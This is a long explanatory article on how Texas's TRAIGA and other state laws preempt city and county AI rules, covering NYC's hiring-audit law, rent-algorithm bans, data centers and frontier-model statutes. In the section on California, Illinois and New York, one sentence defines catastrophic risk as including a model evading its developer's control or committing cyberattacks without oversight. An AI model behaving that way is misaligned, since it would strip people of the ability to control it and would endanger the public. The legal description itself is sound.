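# State Preemption of Local AI Rules: Texas's TRAIGA and Comparable Laws

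## How a state overrules its cities, and the arguments for doing so over AI

In the United States, a state can override the laws of its own cities and counties, which lawyers call preemption. States have long used it on subjects such as guns and wages, and some now use it on artificial intelligence (AI). Texas did so in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which became law on 22 June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. One of its clauses stops Texas cities and counties from regulating AI. Supporters of such clauses fear a "patchwork", in which a company faces different rules in each place it does business. Opponents want people to be able to regulate AI through their local governments.

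### Where cities get their power

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities, so a city can act only with its state's permission. In the nineteenth century John F. Dillon, chief justice of Iowa's supreme court, turned that idea into a rule for judges. According to *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the rule gives a city only the powers that the legislature expressly grants, the powers that those grants necessarily imply, and the powers the city cannot do without. If there is doubt about whether a city has a power, the court rules against the city. The rule reflects Dillon's view that city governments were unwise and extravagant. In 1907 the US Supreme Court likewise held in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* that a state may change or withdraw a city's powers "at its pleasure".

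Most states have since softened Dillon's rule, which lets a city act only where the state has granted it the power. They did so through home rule, a grant in the state's constitution or statutes that lets a city legislate without asking permission each time. According to the Mid-America Regional Council's *Resources on Local Government Authority* (2024), a home-rule city has every power except those that the state expressly prohibits or that conflict with state statute.

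Home rule protects cities from their states less than the name suggests. The oldest version, which Missouri adopted in 1875, gives a city power over "municipal affairs" and shields those affairs from the legislature. But courts decide what counts as a municipal affair, and they have often defined it narrowly. Most home rule states now follow a model that the American Municipal Association published in 1953. Under this model, cities can legislate about as widely as the state itself, but the legislature can override any local law. A city in one of these states can therefore pass an AI ordinance without state permission, but the legislature can override it at its next session.

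Seventeen states have gone further and added protections for local power to their constitutions, many of which instruct judges to interpret that power broadly. *Home Rule Reinforcement* credits these provisions with moderate success against Dillon's rule but finds them a poor defence when a legislature explicitly preempts local law. An instruction to interpret local power broadly helps a city only when the law is open to interpretation.

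### Kinds of preemption, with one invented ordinance

Suppose a city called Millbrook passes an ordinance about landlords who screen tenants with AI. Landlords must tell applicants about the software. If the software rejects an applicant, the landlord must have a person review the application within ten days if the applicant asks.

The state might respond with a statute containing the sentence "No city may regulate artificial intelligence." This is express preemption, and it would void Millbrook's ordinance. The only remaining dispute would be over what the statute covers, such as whether a simple scoring formula counts as "artificial intelligence." Illinois's HB 5221 is a real and thoroughly drafted example. According to Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), the bill makes regulating the processing of personal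 data an "exclusive power and function of the State" and explicitly denies home rule power. The Center, which tracks preemption and opposes what it considers abuses of it, counts HB 5221 among the bills that would preempt all local AI regulation.

Without such a sentence, a court has to work out what the legislature intended. It may conclude that the state has regulated tenant screening so completely that it left no room for local rules. This is called field preemption, and it overrides every local rule on the subject, so Millbrook's ordinance would be invalid even if it copied the state law word for word.

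Conflict preemption removes less local law than field preemption. Suppose state law requires landlords to give applicants a final answer within three days. Millbrook's ten-day review would obstruct that requirement, so it would be preempted. The city's rule that landlords must tell applicants about the software would stand because it doesn't conflict with state law. An express clause can preempt as much as field preemption or as little as conflict preemption, depending on how the legislature writes it. Judges have considerable discretion when they infer preemption from a statute that doesn't mention it, which is one reason for a legislature that wants a certain result to include an express clause.

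A state that does regulate must also decide whether its rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose it requires landlords only to disclose screening software. If that rule is a floor, Millbrook can keep its human review requirement. If it is a ceiling, no local government in the state can require more than disclosure.

### What cities have done about AI

New York City's law on hiring software is the best-known example and has a longer record than most. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand, name the qualifications the tool will assess, and let candidates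 ask for another selection process. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

In the bias audit, the auditor mainly calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The employer has to publish the ratio but doesn't have to stop using the tool, however low the ratio is.

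The rules also leave a broad loophole, because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer that weighs the software's score equally with an interview has no duties under the law.

This makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Both figures are under 5%, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell which from a careers page.

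In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The review covered enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the audit, reports that 75% of the auditors' test complaints to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

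Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They work for a consultancy that helps employers with AI audits, so they have some interest in stricter enforcement, but they also report the department's side. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complain, to search systematically for violators without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Those refusals matter more than the acceptances, since job applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't know to complain.

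Since then, the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). New York's city council has passed a ban on personalized pricing, and the department has proposed a rule on AI chatbots, while the evidence on the city's first AI rule remains poor.

Other cities have regulated narrower uses. In 2019 San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Since 14 October 2024 it has also prohibited software that uses competitors' private data to recommend rents. The ban covers both selling and using such software, according to the City of San Francisco's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco* (2024). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, and each apartment and each month counts as a separate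 violation. A tenant is now suing the property manager Greystar under the ordinance, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026).

It is debatable whether a rent calculator counts as "AI", since much of this software would have been called statistics twenty years ago. Whether a state clause preempting local AI rules covers it depends on how the statute defines the term.

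### The case for one rulebook, premise by premise

The argument for uniform rules goes roughly like this:

1. Software crosses city lines, so one city's rule affects business elsewhere.
2. Compliance costs rise with each additional rulebook.
3. Small firms suffer most from those costs.
4. Cities lack the expertise to regulate AI well.

Therefore the state should make the rules, and cities should not.

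The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, argues in *The Balancing Act* (2023) that limits on local power are meant to keep local governments focused on "what they handle best: local matters". The paper is not about AI, but the same reasoning could also apply to local AI rules. On AI, Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* quotes ALEC's view that any restriction on lawful computing must be narrowly tailored and "demonstrably necessary" to a compelling government interest. This idea underlies "right to compute" laws, but it is a different argument because it would count against a single statewide rule as much as against fifty local ones.

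Leslie Zellers, a legal lead at the Local Solutions Support Center, rejects both arguments. Zellers told Route Fifty that there is no absolute right to compute, and that governments can have legitimate reasons to limit access to AI, such as protecting children or older people from scams. On the patchwork argument, Zellers thinks companies go to the state because it is "just too hard for them to control what every local government does". That may well be true, but a company can have a selfish reason for making a sound argument, so critics still need to address the argument's premises.

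The decisions that cities have regulated mostly happen in a particular place, even though the software crosses city lines. New York's law concerns jobs and promotions in New York, and San Francisco's concerns apartments in San Francisco. A company can comply with either law without changing what it does in Denver. The people affected also live in these cities, and they can reach a city council more easily than a state legislature. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes the New York council's first citywide AI hearing, held in October 2026, where technology companies, former AI researchers and advocates for workers appeared.

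The premise is much stronger for rules on how a company builds an AI model. A developer cannot sensibly train one model for Seattle and another for Spokane, so one city's rule on training would affect the model everyone uses. The case for stopping cities would be good if they were regulating training, but the hiring and rent laws don't do that.

The premise does not apply where the city is the customer. When San Francisco bars its police from using facial recognition, outside companies lose a sale but have no new rule to comply with. The same is true of the moratorium on generative AI in city schools that the NYC Mayor's Office announced in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). A private employer may decide which software its staff use, and it is hard to see why a city should have less say over its own. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments,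 also warned Congress in *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025) that preemption would make communities less willing to try out AI in public services. The warning was about a federal proposal, but a city that cannot set terms for a pilot project has the same reason for caution whether Congress or the state took away that power.

**Each additional set of local rules raises compliance costs**, as the rent laws show. In its advice to landlords, Morgan Lewis recommends a table that matches each ordinance's start date with the dates when each property used the software. It also warns that a product that satisfies a federal settlement may still need checking against each city's definitions. For hiring, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) tells national employers to expect notices and documentation tailored to each jurisdiction.

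Neither firm puts a dollar figure on any of this. The argument depends on the marginal cost rather than the total, meaning what the tenth ordinance adds for a company that already complies with nine. A tenth ordinance that copies the ninth may add an afternoon of a lawyer's time, while one that defines the forbidden software differently may require a different product. Weighing that cost also requires an estimate of what the rules achieve. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, which could help with that estimate.

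There is some evidence that hiring rules change employers' behavior. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some New York employers gave up AI hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. Supporters of uniform rules will object that useful software went unused, while people worried about biased software will conclude that the law is working. One can't say who is right without knowing how good the abandoned tools were.

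**Small firms suffer most.** A legal review costs a firm with ten employees about as much as a firm with ten thousand, so it burdens the small firm more. But this is true of regulation in general, including state law. Preemption reduces the number of rulebooks, which mainly helps companies that operate in many cities. A small landlord in Spokane has only one city ordinance to read, and the companies with properties in a dozen cities are mostly large. The exception is the small software firm that sells everywhere, which deserves more attention than it gets.

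Cities can also draft their rules to reduce the problem. Portland, Oregon, applies triple damages under its ban on algorithmic rent-setting to owners of 16 or more units. New York City lets employers that use the same hiring tool rely on one bias audit, as long as they contribute any historical data they have. But the city's Local Law 144 makes no exception for small employers, and perhaps it should.

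**Cities lack expertise.** This is the uniformity side's best-supported argument, and the evidence comes from New York City. The country's largest city missed most of the potential problems in 32 published audits, so a town of 40,000 is unlikely to do better. City & State (2026) reported that a later review by the same Comptroller found the city still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use.

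Still, the problems in the hiring audit arose partly because the city didn't use expertise it already had. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help and mostly didn't. States also have trouble implementing AI laws. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, but Cunningham and Witt report that by June the state had postponed the rules on how to do it. And some local laws require little expertise from city staff. San Francisco's tenants can sue under the rent ban themselves, so enforcement does not depend on a hotline operator understanding the technology.

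Two further arguments for local control are that cities can act sooner and that others can learn from their experiments. By March 2025, four cities had banned rent-setting algorithms while statewide bans lagged, according to Stateline's *Cities lead bans on algorithmic rent hikes as states lag behind* (2025). Cunningham and Witt trace part of Connecticut's new AI law, SB5, to laws such as New York's. Connecticut kept the duty to tell applicants about hiring software but left out the compulsory bias audit. Whether or not that choice was wise, the state had a working example to examine, including its flaws.

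### How large the patchwork is, and whether a floor would fix it

The patchwork of local AI rules exists, but it is small and concentrated in a few subjects. The United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, yet Morgan Lewis lists only 14 city and county laws on rent algorithms, in eight states and none in Texas. Thirteen had taken effect by August 2026, and the law in Rockville, Maryland, follows in January 2027. New York City also has a law on hiring software, and there are scattered local rules on other uses. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by New York City's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, found that enacted AI laws nationwide remain limited in number and reach despite the many bills proposed.

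Within rents, however, the differences are real. Four examples:

| Place | What a violator may owe |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Up to $1,000 per violation, counted by apartment and month |
| Seattle | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| Philadelphia | $2,000 per violation, or triple the tenant's losses |
| Providence | Up to $500 a day per violation |

Differences in penalties are only a nuisance, since a landlord who obeys the laws pays none. The laws' definitions also vary, which is worse because they determine what software the landlord can buy. More cities have bills pending. Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that preventing a patchwork of 500 laws is easier than undoing one.

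Free speech claims, as well as preemption, threaten these laws. A federal judge in Manhattan has temporarily blocked New York State's ban on rent-setting software, finding the software company RealPage "marginally" likely to win its free speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider. If the judge's reasoning holds up, courts could also strike down city bans in states that have not preempted them.

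A floor does little to address the cost argument, though it looks like the natural compromise. The state sets a minimum and cities may add to it, so a company operating across the state must still check every city's rules. It might face fewer local laws in practice, because a decent state rule leaves cities less reason to act, but only a ceiling guarantees that.

A state could also preempt cities only in part. It could set the definitions and format for bias audits and let each city decide whether to require them, which would remove most of the duplicated work. Or it could bar stricter local rules only on subjects it has regulated itself, and exempt cities' decisions about their own police and purchasing.

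That last condition matters because the cost argument supports having one rulebook. When a state forbids local rules on a subject and has no rule of its own, companies get uniformity only because nobody is regulating them. That may be the right policy for some uses of AI, but its supporters need a better reason than the inconvenience of reading 14 ordinances to leave the hiring tool or the rent algorithm unregulated.

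## The Texas law: what its preemption clause says and reaches

TRAIGA's preemption clause is a single sentence in section 552.003 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, part of the Texas Legislature's chapter *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). The chapter "supersedes and preempts any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a political subdivision has adopted "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". The clause is enough to void most laws a Texas city might pass about private companies' AI, but its effect on rules a city sets for itself is much less clear.

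### The clause phrase by phrase

The phrase "supersedes and preempts" covers ordinances adopted before the Act as well as later ones. The clause does not require a conflict with state law, so an ordinance that repeated chapter 552 word for word would also be void.

The list of local measures includes resolutions. Councils mostly use ordinances to bind the public and resolutions to direct the city's own business, such as telling the city manager to write a policy, so the word alone suggests that legislators meant to reach internal decisions. But the list ends with "or other regulation", which implies that the earlier items count only when they regulate someone, and judges often read lists this way.

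The chapter does not define "political subdivision", which ordinarily includes cities, counties, school districts and special-purpose districts. It does define "governmental entity", its term for the public bodies that must obey some of its prohibitions, and that definition excludes hospital districts. A hospital district is still a political subdivision, so the Act removes any power it had to regulate AI but exempts it from some of the limits on how public bodies use AI.

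The clause covers the "use" of AI and does not mention development. Several of the Act's prohibitions apply to people who "develop or deploy" a system, so the drafters could have used a broader phrase in the clause. A city could argue that the clause doesn't cover a rule on how companies train models. That would be an odd result, since the case for a single set of rules is strongest for training. The state could reply that the bill's official caption describes the whole Act as "regulation of the use" of AI, although the Act also covers development.

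The final bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defines AI as any computer system that infers from its input data what outputs to produce, including predictions and recommendations. Software that analyzes the market and recommends a rent probably fits this definition, while a spreadsheet that adds 3% to last year's rent probably doesn't, because it infers nothing. A city that wanted to regulate rent-setting software would have to argue over whether anything between these two examples counts as AI.

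The clause has no exceptions for stricter local rules, police, purchasing or anything else. It follows, almost word for word, section 541.205 of the same code, the part of the state's 2023 privacy law that preempts local rules on companies' processing of personal data. But TRAIGA accompanies its clause with far less regulation than the privacy law, which gives Texans a set of rights over their data and imposes matching duties on companies.

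### How the clause grew while the bill shrank

The first version of TRAIGA was HB 1709, which state representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced in December 2024. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2024), the bill would have required companies using a "high-risk" AI system to assess the system's impact every year, tell consumers how it figured in decisions about them, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Consumers could have appealed harmful decisions. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a decision about something important, such as a job, a home or a loan.

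HB 1709 also had a preemption clause, but it covered only local rules on high-risk systems, which the state would have regulated heavily. A city could still have made rules about a shop's customer service chatbot.

Capriglione filed a replacement bill, HB 149, on 14 March 2025, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025). It dropped the annual assessments and most of the other duties on private companies. It also dropped the word "high-risk" from the preemption clause. The clause in the Texas Legislature's introduced text already had the wording that is now law, which applies to local rules on all AI systems.

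The Senate then widened the preemption clause further by broadening the bill's definition of AI, without changing the clause's wording. The House-passed text had defined AI as machine learning and related technology that uses data to train statistical models. The Senate substituted the broader definition based on inference. It passed the bill 31–0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the changes a week later by 121 votes to 17.

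The legislative documents do little to explain any of this. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the House committee simply restates the clause, as do the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) from April and a second Senate Research Center analysis from May. The statements of purpose in the Senate analyses mention privacy, bias and innovation but not inconsistent local rules. Capriglione told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the aim was to protect people "from some of the biggest harms" without being overburdensome, and that legislators had listened to industry. Those reasons support a light state law but don't explain why cities should have no law at all.

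The most likely reason the preemption clause lost the word "high-risk" is that HB 149 no longer used that category, so a drafter who carried over the old clause would have had to delete it. If so, the clause's largest expansion was a side effect of weakening the rest of the bill. This is a guess, and legislators may well have wanted the broader version.

### What Texas put in place of local rules

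For private companies, chapter 552 is mainly a short list of prohibitions. Nobody may develop or deploy AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or any AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. Other provisions ban systems made solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, and chatbots that intentionally describe sexual conduct while posing as a child. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

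The Act's discrimination ban depends almost entirely on intent, which makes it very different from a bias audit. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. If an employer's software selected Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, that figure alone would not establish a violation.

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the chapter, apart from licensing agencies that may add their own sanctions once a court has found a violation. The process runs as follows:

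1. A consumer complains through the attorney general's website, which had to offer a complaint form by 1 September 2026.
2. The attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information about the system, its data and its known limitations.
3. If the attorney general concludes that there is a violation, the company gets written notice and 60 days to cure it.
4. If the company fixes the problem and documents the fix, there is no lawsuit. Otherwise the attorney general can seek penalties and a court order.

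Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The law does not allow private lawsuits. A company has a defence if it found the problem through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework.

Ferraro and Saber (2025) predicted in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law would expose many companies to investigation and few to punishment. That seems right, because a single unsworn complaint can start an inquiry, but intent is hard to prove and the cure period lets most offenders avoid punishment. Capriglione gave IAPP a more alarming example, in which an insurer's AI wrongly denies coverage to 5,000 homeowners and the insurer is liable for each denial. At $80,000 per denial, the total would be $400 million.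 But the discrimination ban exempts insurers already subject to insurance discrimination laws, and a mistaken denial would not show the intent that the Act's main prohibitions require.

Job applicants rejected by hiring software may also be unable to file the complaint that starts the Act's own investigation process, even though the discrimination ban covers hiring. The complaint form is for a "consumer", and the Act's definition of that term excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context".

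The Act also regulates cities' own use of AI. "Governmental entity" includes the departments and offices of political subdivisions, so a city department may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment or violate their rights. It also may not use AI to identify people from biometric data or scraped images without their consent if gathering the data would infringe their rights. Government agencies must tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. McKamie (2026), in *LLMs in Municipal Practice*, a guide for Texas city attorneys, reads that duty as covering chatbots on city websites and permit portals.

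### Three ordinances and the courts

Texas cities with more than 5,000 residents can adopt home-rule charters, but the state constitution forbids ordinances that are inconsistent with state statutes. Texas courts start by assuming that city and state law can coexist. In *City of Richardson v. Responsible Dog Owners of Texas* (1990), the Texas Supreme Court held that a state law on a subject does not by itself bar cities from regulating that subject. In *Dallas Merchant's and Concessionaire's Association v. City of Dallas* (1993), it held that the legislature can limit home-rule power only if it does so "with unmistakable clarity".

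Cities still often lose preemption cases. Dallas lost that case, which concerned alcohol sales near homes. Laredo lost its ban on single-use checkout bags in 2018, when the court found a state statute on containers clear enough to preempt it. Texas counties are in a weaker position because they have no home rule and can act only where the state has given them power.

If Houston copied New York City's law on hiring software, section 552.003 would clearly preempt the ordinance, which would regulate private companies' use of AI. A harder case would be an ordinance that never mentions AI but requires an audit of every scored hiring test, including those on paper. A court would have to decide whether a general rule "regards" AI because most of the tests it covers are software. The city would have a reasonable argument under section 552.003, but the 2023 statute discussed below would be another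 obstacle.

It is harder to say whether the clause preempts a city's ban on facial recognition by its own police. Facial recognition easily meets the definition of AI, and a council would impose the ban by ordinance or resolution, both of which the clause lists. The state could add that chapter 552 already limits how public bodies identify people from biometric data, and that a total ban goes further than the legislature chose to go. The city would reply that telling its own employees what equipment to use is management, and that the legislature had to be unmistakably clear if it wanted to take that power away.

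The city probably has the better argument. The Act requires courts to construe it broadly to promote four listed purposes, but this doesn't hurt the city much, because those purposes include protecting people from foreseeable risks and don't include uniformity. The word "any" does weaken the city's argument, and a judge who prefers to stop at the plain text could rule for the state.

A council can reduce the risk by refusing to buy the technology, because a decision not to sign a contract is hard to describe as a regulation. In Austin, a disputed contract for AI cameras in parks came off the council's agenda for a second time in February 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026). The council also voted unanimously that day for the City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution that sets a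 framework for the city's use of surveillance technology. The vote came five weeks after TRAIGA took effect, so Austin evidently believes it can still govern its own surveillance.

A city's AI policy for its own staff is even less likely to be preempted. McKamie concludes that the Act preempts ordinances directed at private AI use but that cities may "govern their own internal AI use through administrative policy". This is one municipal lawyer's reading, and the preemption clause contains no such exception, but the rest of the Act supports it. The Act creates a state AI council that must train local governments in using AI, which would make little sense if they could not instruct their employees on its use. Other state rules also support this reading. City of Arlington's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which the city council adopted by resolution in 2026, cites TRAIGA among the state requirements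 it is meant to satisfy, so it would be perverse for the Act to void it.

### The 2023 law that may already bar such ordinances

Before TRAIGA, Texas had already restricted local regulation through the Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023 (HB 2127), which opponents call the "Death Star" law. The act bars cities and counties from regulating conduct in any field that a provision of one of eight state codes occupies, unless another statute expressly authorizes it. These codes include the Business and Commerce Code, the Labor Code and the Property Code.

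HB 2127 doesn't define a "field", so its reach is uncertain. But the Labor Code provision expressly lists hiring practices among the occupied fields, for employers other than cities and counties. Houston's copy of the hiring law would therefore be vulnerable to preemption even without section 552.003, and so would the version that never mentions AI. TRAIGA is in the Business and Commerce Code, which gives companies an argument that AI as a whole is now an occupied field. That argument could also cover rules on development, which section 552.003 does not mention.

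The greater practical difference is who can sue. TRAIGA provides no private right of action, so a company facing a city's AI ordinance would have to raise preemption as a defence or seek a declaration under general law. HB 2127 lets anyone injured or threatened with injury by a barred ordinance sue the city or county after three months' notice. Trade associations can sue on their members' behalf, and a winning challenger can recover legal fees. A city attorney who thinks an ordinance has an even chance of surviving in court may still advise against it, since the city could have to pay both sides' lawyers.

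Houston, San Antonio and El Paso challenged HB 2127, and in August 2023 a Travis County judge declared it unconstitutional. In July 2025 the Third Court of Appeals reversed that ruling and dismissed the cities' case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The cities had argued, among other things, that a legislature can't reverse the constitutional arrangement by making them guess which fields the state has occupied. A city could raise that argument again if a private party sues it over a particular ordinance. The argument would help little against section 552.003, because that section specifies the subject it preempts.

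### Data centers

The loudest local complaint about TRAIGA concerns data centers. The Austin Chronicle argued in early 2026 that preemption leaves cities to manage the consequences of AI's growth "without authority over the technology that drives it". One consequence is water use. The Chronicle cites an estimate from the Houston Advanced Research Center, a nonprofit research group, that Texas data centers used 25 billion gallons of water in 2025 and could use 161 billion in 2030.

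The Chronicle is a poor guide to the Act, however. It cites a ban on AI that discriminates by political viewpoint, which was in the introduced bill but is not in chapter 552. It also presents Austin's internal AI standards as a response to preemption, but the dates don't fit. It describes a memorandum of 23 December 2025 as telling the city manager to create standards, but that memorandum, *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025), is the staff's answer to instructions the council gave in April, before the Senate voted on HB 149. *Council looks to expand AI policies* (Austin Monitor, 2025) reported at the time that the April resolution, which covered audits, human oversight and a study of data centers, built on a policy from February 2024.

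A January 2026 draft from the City of Austin (2026) proposed that managers consult the city workers' union on decisions to use AI that might eliminate jobs. The city council passed an amended version 11–0 in February, according to the council tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

Section 552.003 almost certainly does not stop a city from zoning data centers. A zoning rule governs where a building may go and how large it may be, and it applies to a data center whether or not its servers run AI. Capriglione himself seems to see AI regulation and data center zoning as separate matters. He objected to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws partly because it might prevent cities from approving data centers, and he would be unlikely to worry about that if he believed his own bill had already taken the decision away from them. A city could still create a problem for itself by writing an ordinance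 specifically against "AI data centers". It would do better to regulate size, noise, water and power.

Austin is doing roughly that. Its council has asked for binding data center rules by the end of 2026, including rules on which kinds to allow within city limits, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to regulate data centers*. Staff must tell the council about any project that would need more than 20 megawatts of electricity or 85 million gallons of water a year, regardless of what its computers do.

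Electricity is the harder constraint, and it comes from other law. According to Laake's memo, the state's utility commission requires Austin Energy, the city's power company, to serve customers in its area, although engineering studies affect how and when. Data centers used to request up to 30 megawatts and now routinely request 300 or more, about a tenth of the utility's peak load. If a developer cancels after the utility has started building a substation, other customers may have to pay for it. SB 6, a 2025 state law, makes the largest users contribute to connection costs, and Austin plans to require letters of credit and delay new loads until the upgrades they need are complete.

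Cities have more control over water. Austin's code already requires new data centers near a reclaimed water line to use that water for cooling. The ten customers that Austin's water utility identified as possible data centers nearly doubled their water use between 2023 and 2024, but only to 0.28% of the city's total. A researcher interviewed by the Chronicle said that Corpus Christi, the paper's example of a city in trouble, has imposed strict water restrictions but lets industry pay a small fee to avoid them. If so, the city could raise the fee.

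Local control is much weaker outside city limits because Texas counties generally have no zoning power, which was true long before TRAIGA. Repealing section 552.003 would not let rural counties zone data centers or end Austin Energy's obligation to serve them.

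## How other states limit local AI rules

Texas voids local rules on the use of any AI system. California and Illinois also preempt local AI rules, but only for the few companies that train the most powerful models. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law instead requires every government in the state, including the state itself, to meet a demanding legal test before it restricts computing. Summaries of these laws can obscure the differences, which matter to a city that wants to regulate hiring software or chatbots.

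### Frontier models: California, Illinois and New York

California, Illinois and New York have each passed a law on "frontier developers", meaning companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The three laws share most of their wording, and all address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

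California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) preempts a local measure only if a city or other local body adopted it on or after 1 January 2025 and it specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco's rules on rent software and police facial recognition do not concern that subject, so the law does not preempt them. It also would not preempt a future San Francisco rule on AI in hiring, even if the employer's software ran on a frontier model, because biased hiring is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

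The cutoff date is almost nine months before the governor signed SB 53, so the law also voids any rules cities adopted on the subject while legislators were still working on the bill. The clause is easy to miss because the legislature did not put it in the Business and Professions Code with the developers' duties. California bills that override charter cities often include a finding that the subject is a statewide concern and not a municipal affair, but this clause does not. The omission probably doesn't matter, since courts decide the point for themselves and would find it hard to treat a biological attack as a municipal affair.

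Section 35 of Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State" and calls this a denial of home rule powers under Article VII of the state constitution. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

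This statement is required by the Illinois constitution, which lets a home-rule city regulate a subject alongside the state unless a statute specifically limits the city or makes the state's power exclusive. A detailed state law does not normally displace local rules by itself. An Illinois statute also requires the legislature to specify how and to what extent it is limiting home rule, so drafters use standard wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5288*, a privacy bill from 2020, contains nearly the same statement.

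Section 35 is broader than California's clause because it covers regulation of frontier models for any reason. If Chicago limited what frontier models may tell children, the ordinance would probably be void, while the same ordinance in Los Angeles would not conflict with SB 53's clause. A harder case would be a Chicago ordinance that required shops to tell customers when they are chatting with AI. Many commercial chatbots probably run on frontier models, so a company could argue that the ordinance regulates those models. The city would reply that it regulates how shops treat customers, whichever model they use. The city has the better argument because Illinois law requires a denial of home rule to be specific.

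The bill's history also helps the city a little. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, included a second sentence in Section 35 that barred home-rule cities from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial communications with consumers. That sentence would have blocked Chicago's chatbot ordinance, and the bill had no rule on such disclosures to replace it.

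The enacted text omits that sentence. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed two more amendments on 20 and 21 May, the Senate adopted them, and the House then passed the bill without changes. One of those amendments must have removed the sentence. Senators may have seen consumer disclosures as a separate subject and wanted to leave them to cities, or they may have wanted to keep an unrelated dispute out of a popular bill.

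The Illinois Constitution also makes this kind of preemption harder, through a rule that Texas does not have. An ordinary majority can make a power exclusive to the state if the state exercises it, but taking away a power that the state does not exercise requires three-fifths of each house. SB 315's votes of 52–5 and 110–0 would have easily met the three-fifths requirement, but a more controversial bill might fall short.

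Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, overstates the scope of both clauses. It describes SB 315 as prohibiting Illinois cities from regulating AI and California's law as preempting local regulation of AI, although the same sentence correctly quotes the Illinois wording on frontier models. An employer who relied on the alert might ignore a valid Chicago ordinance on hiring software.

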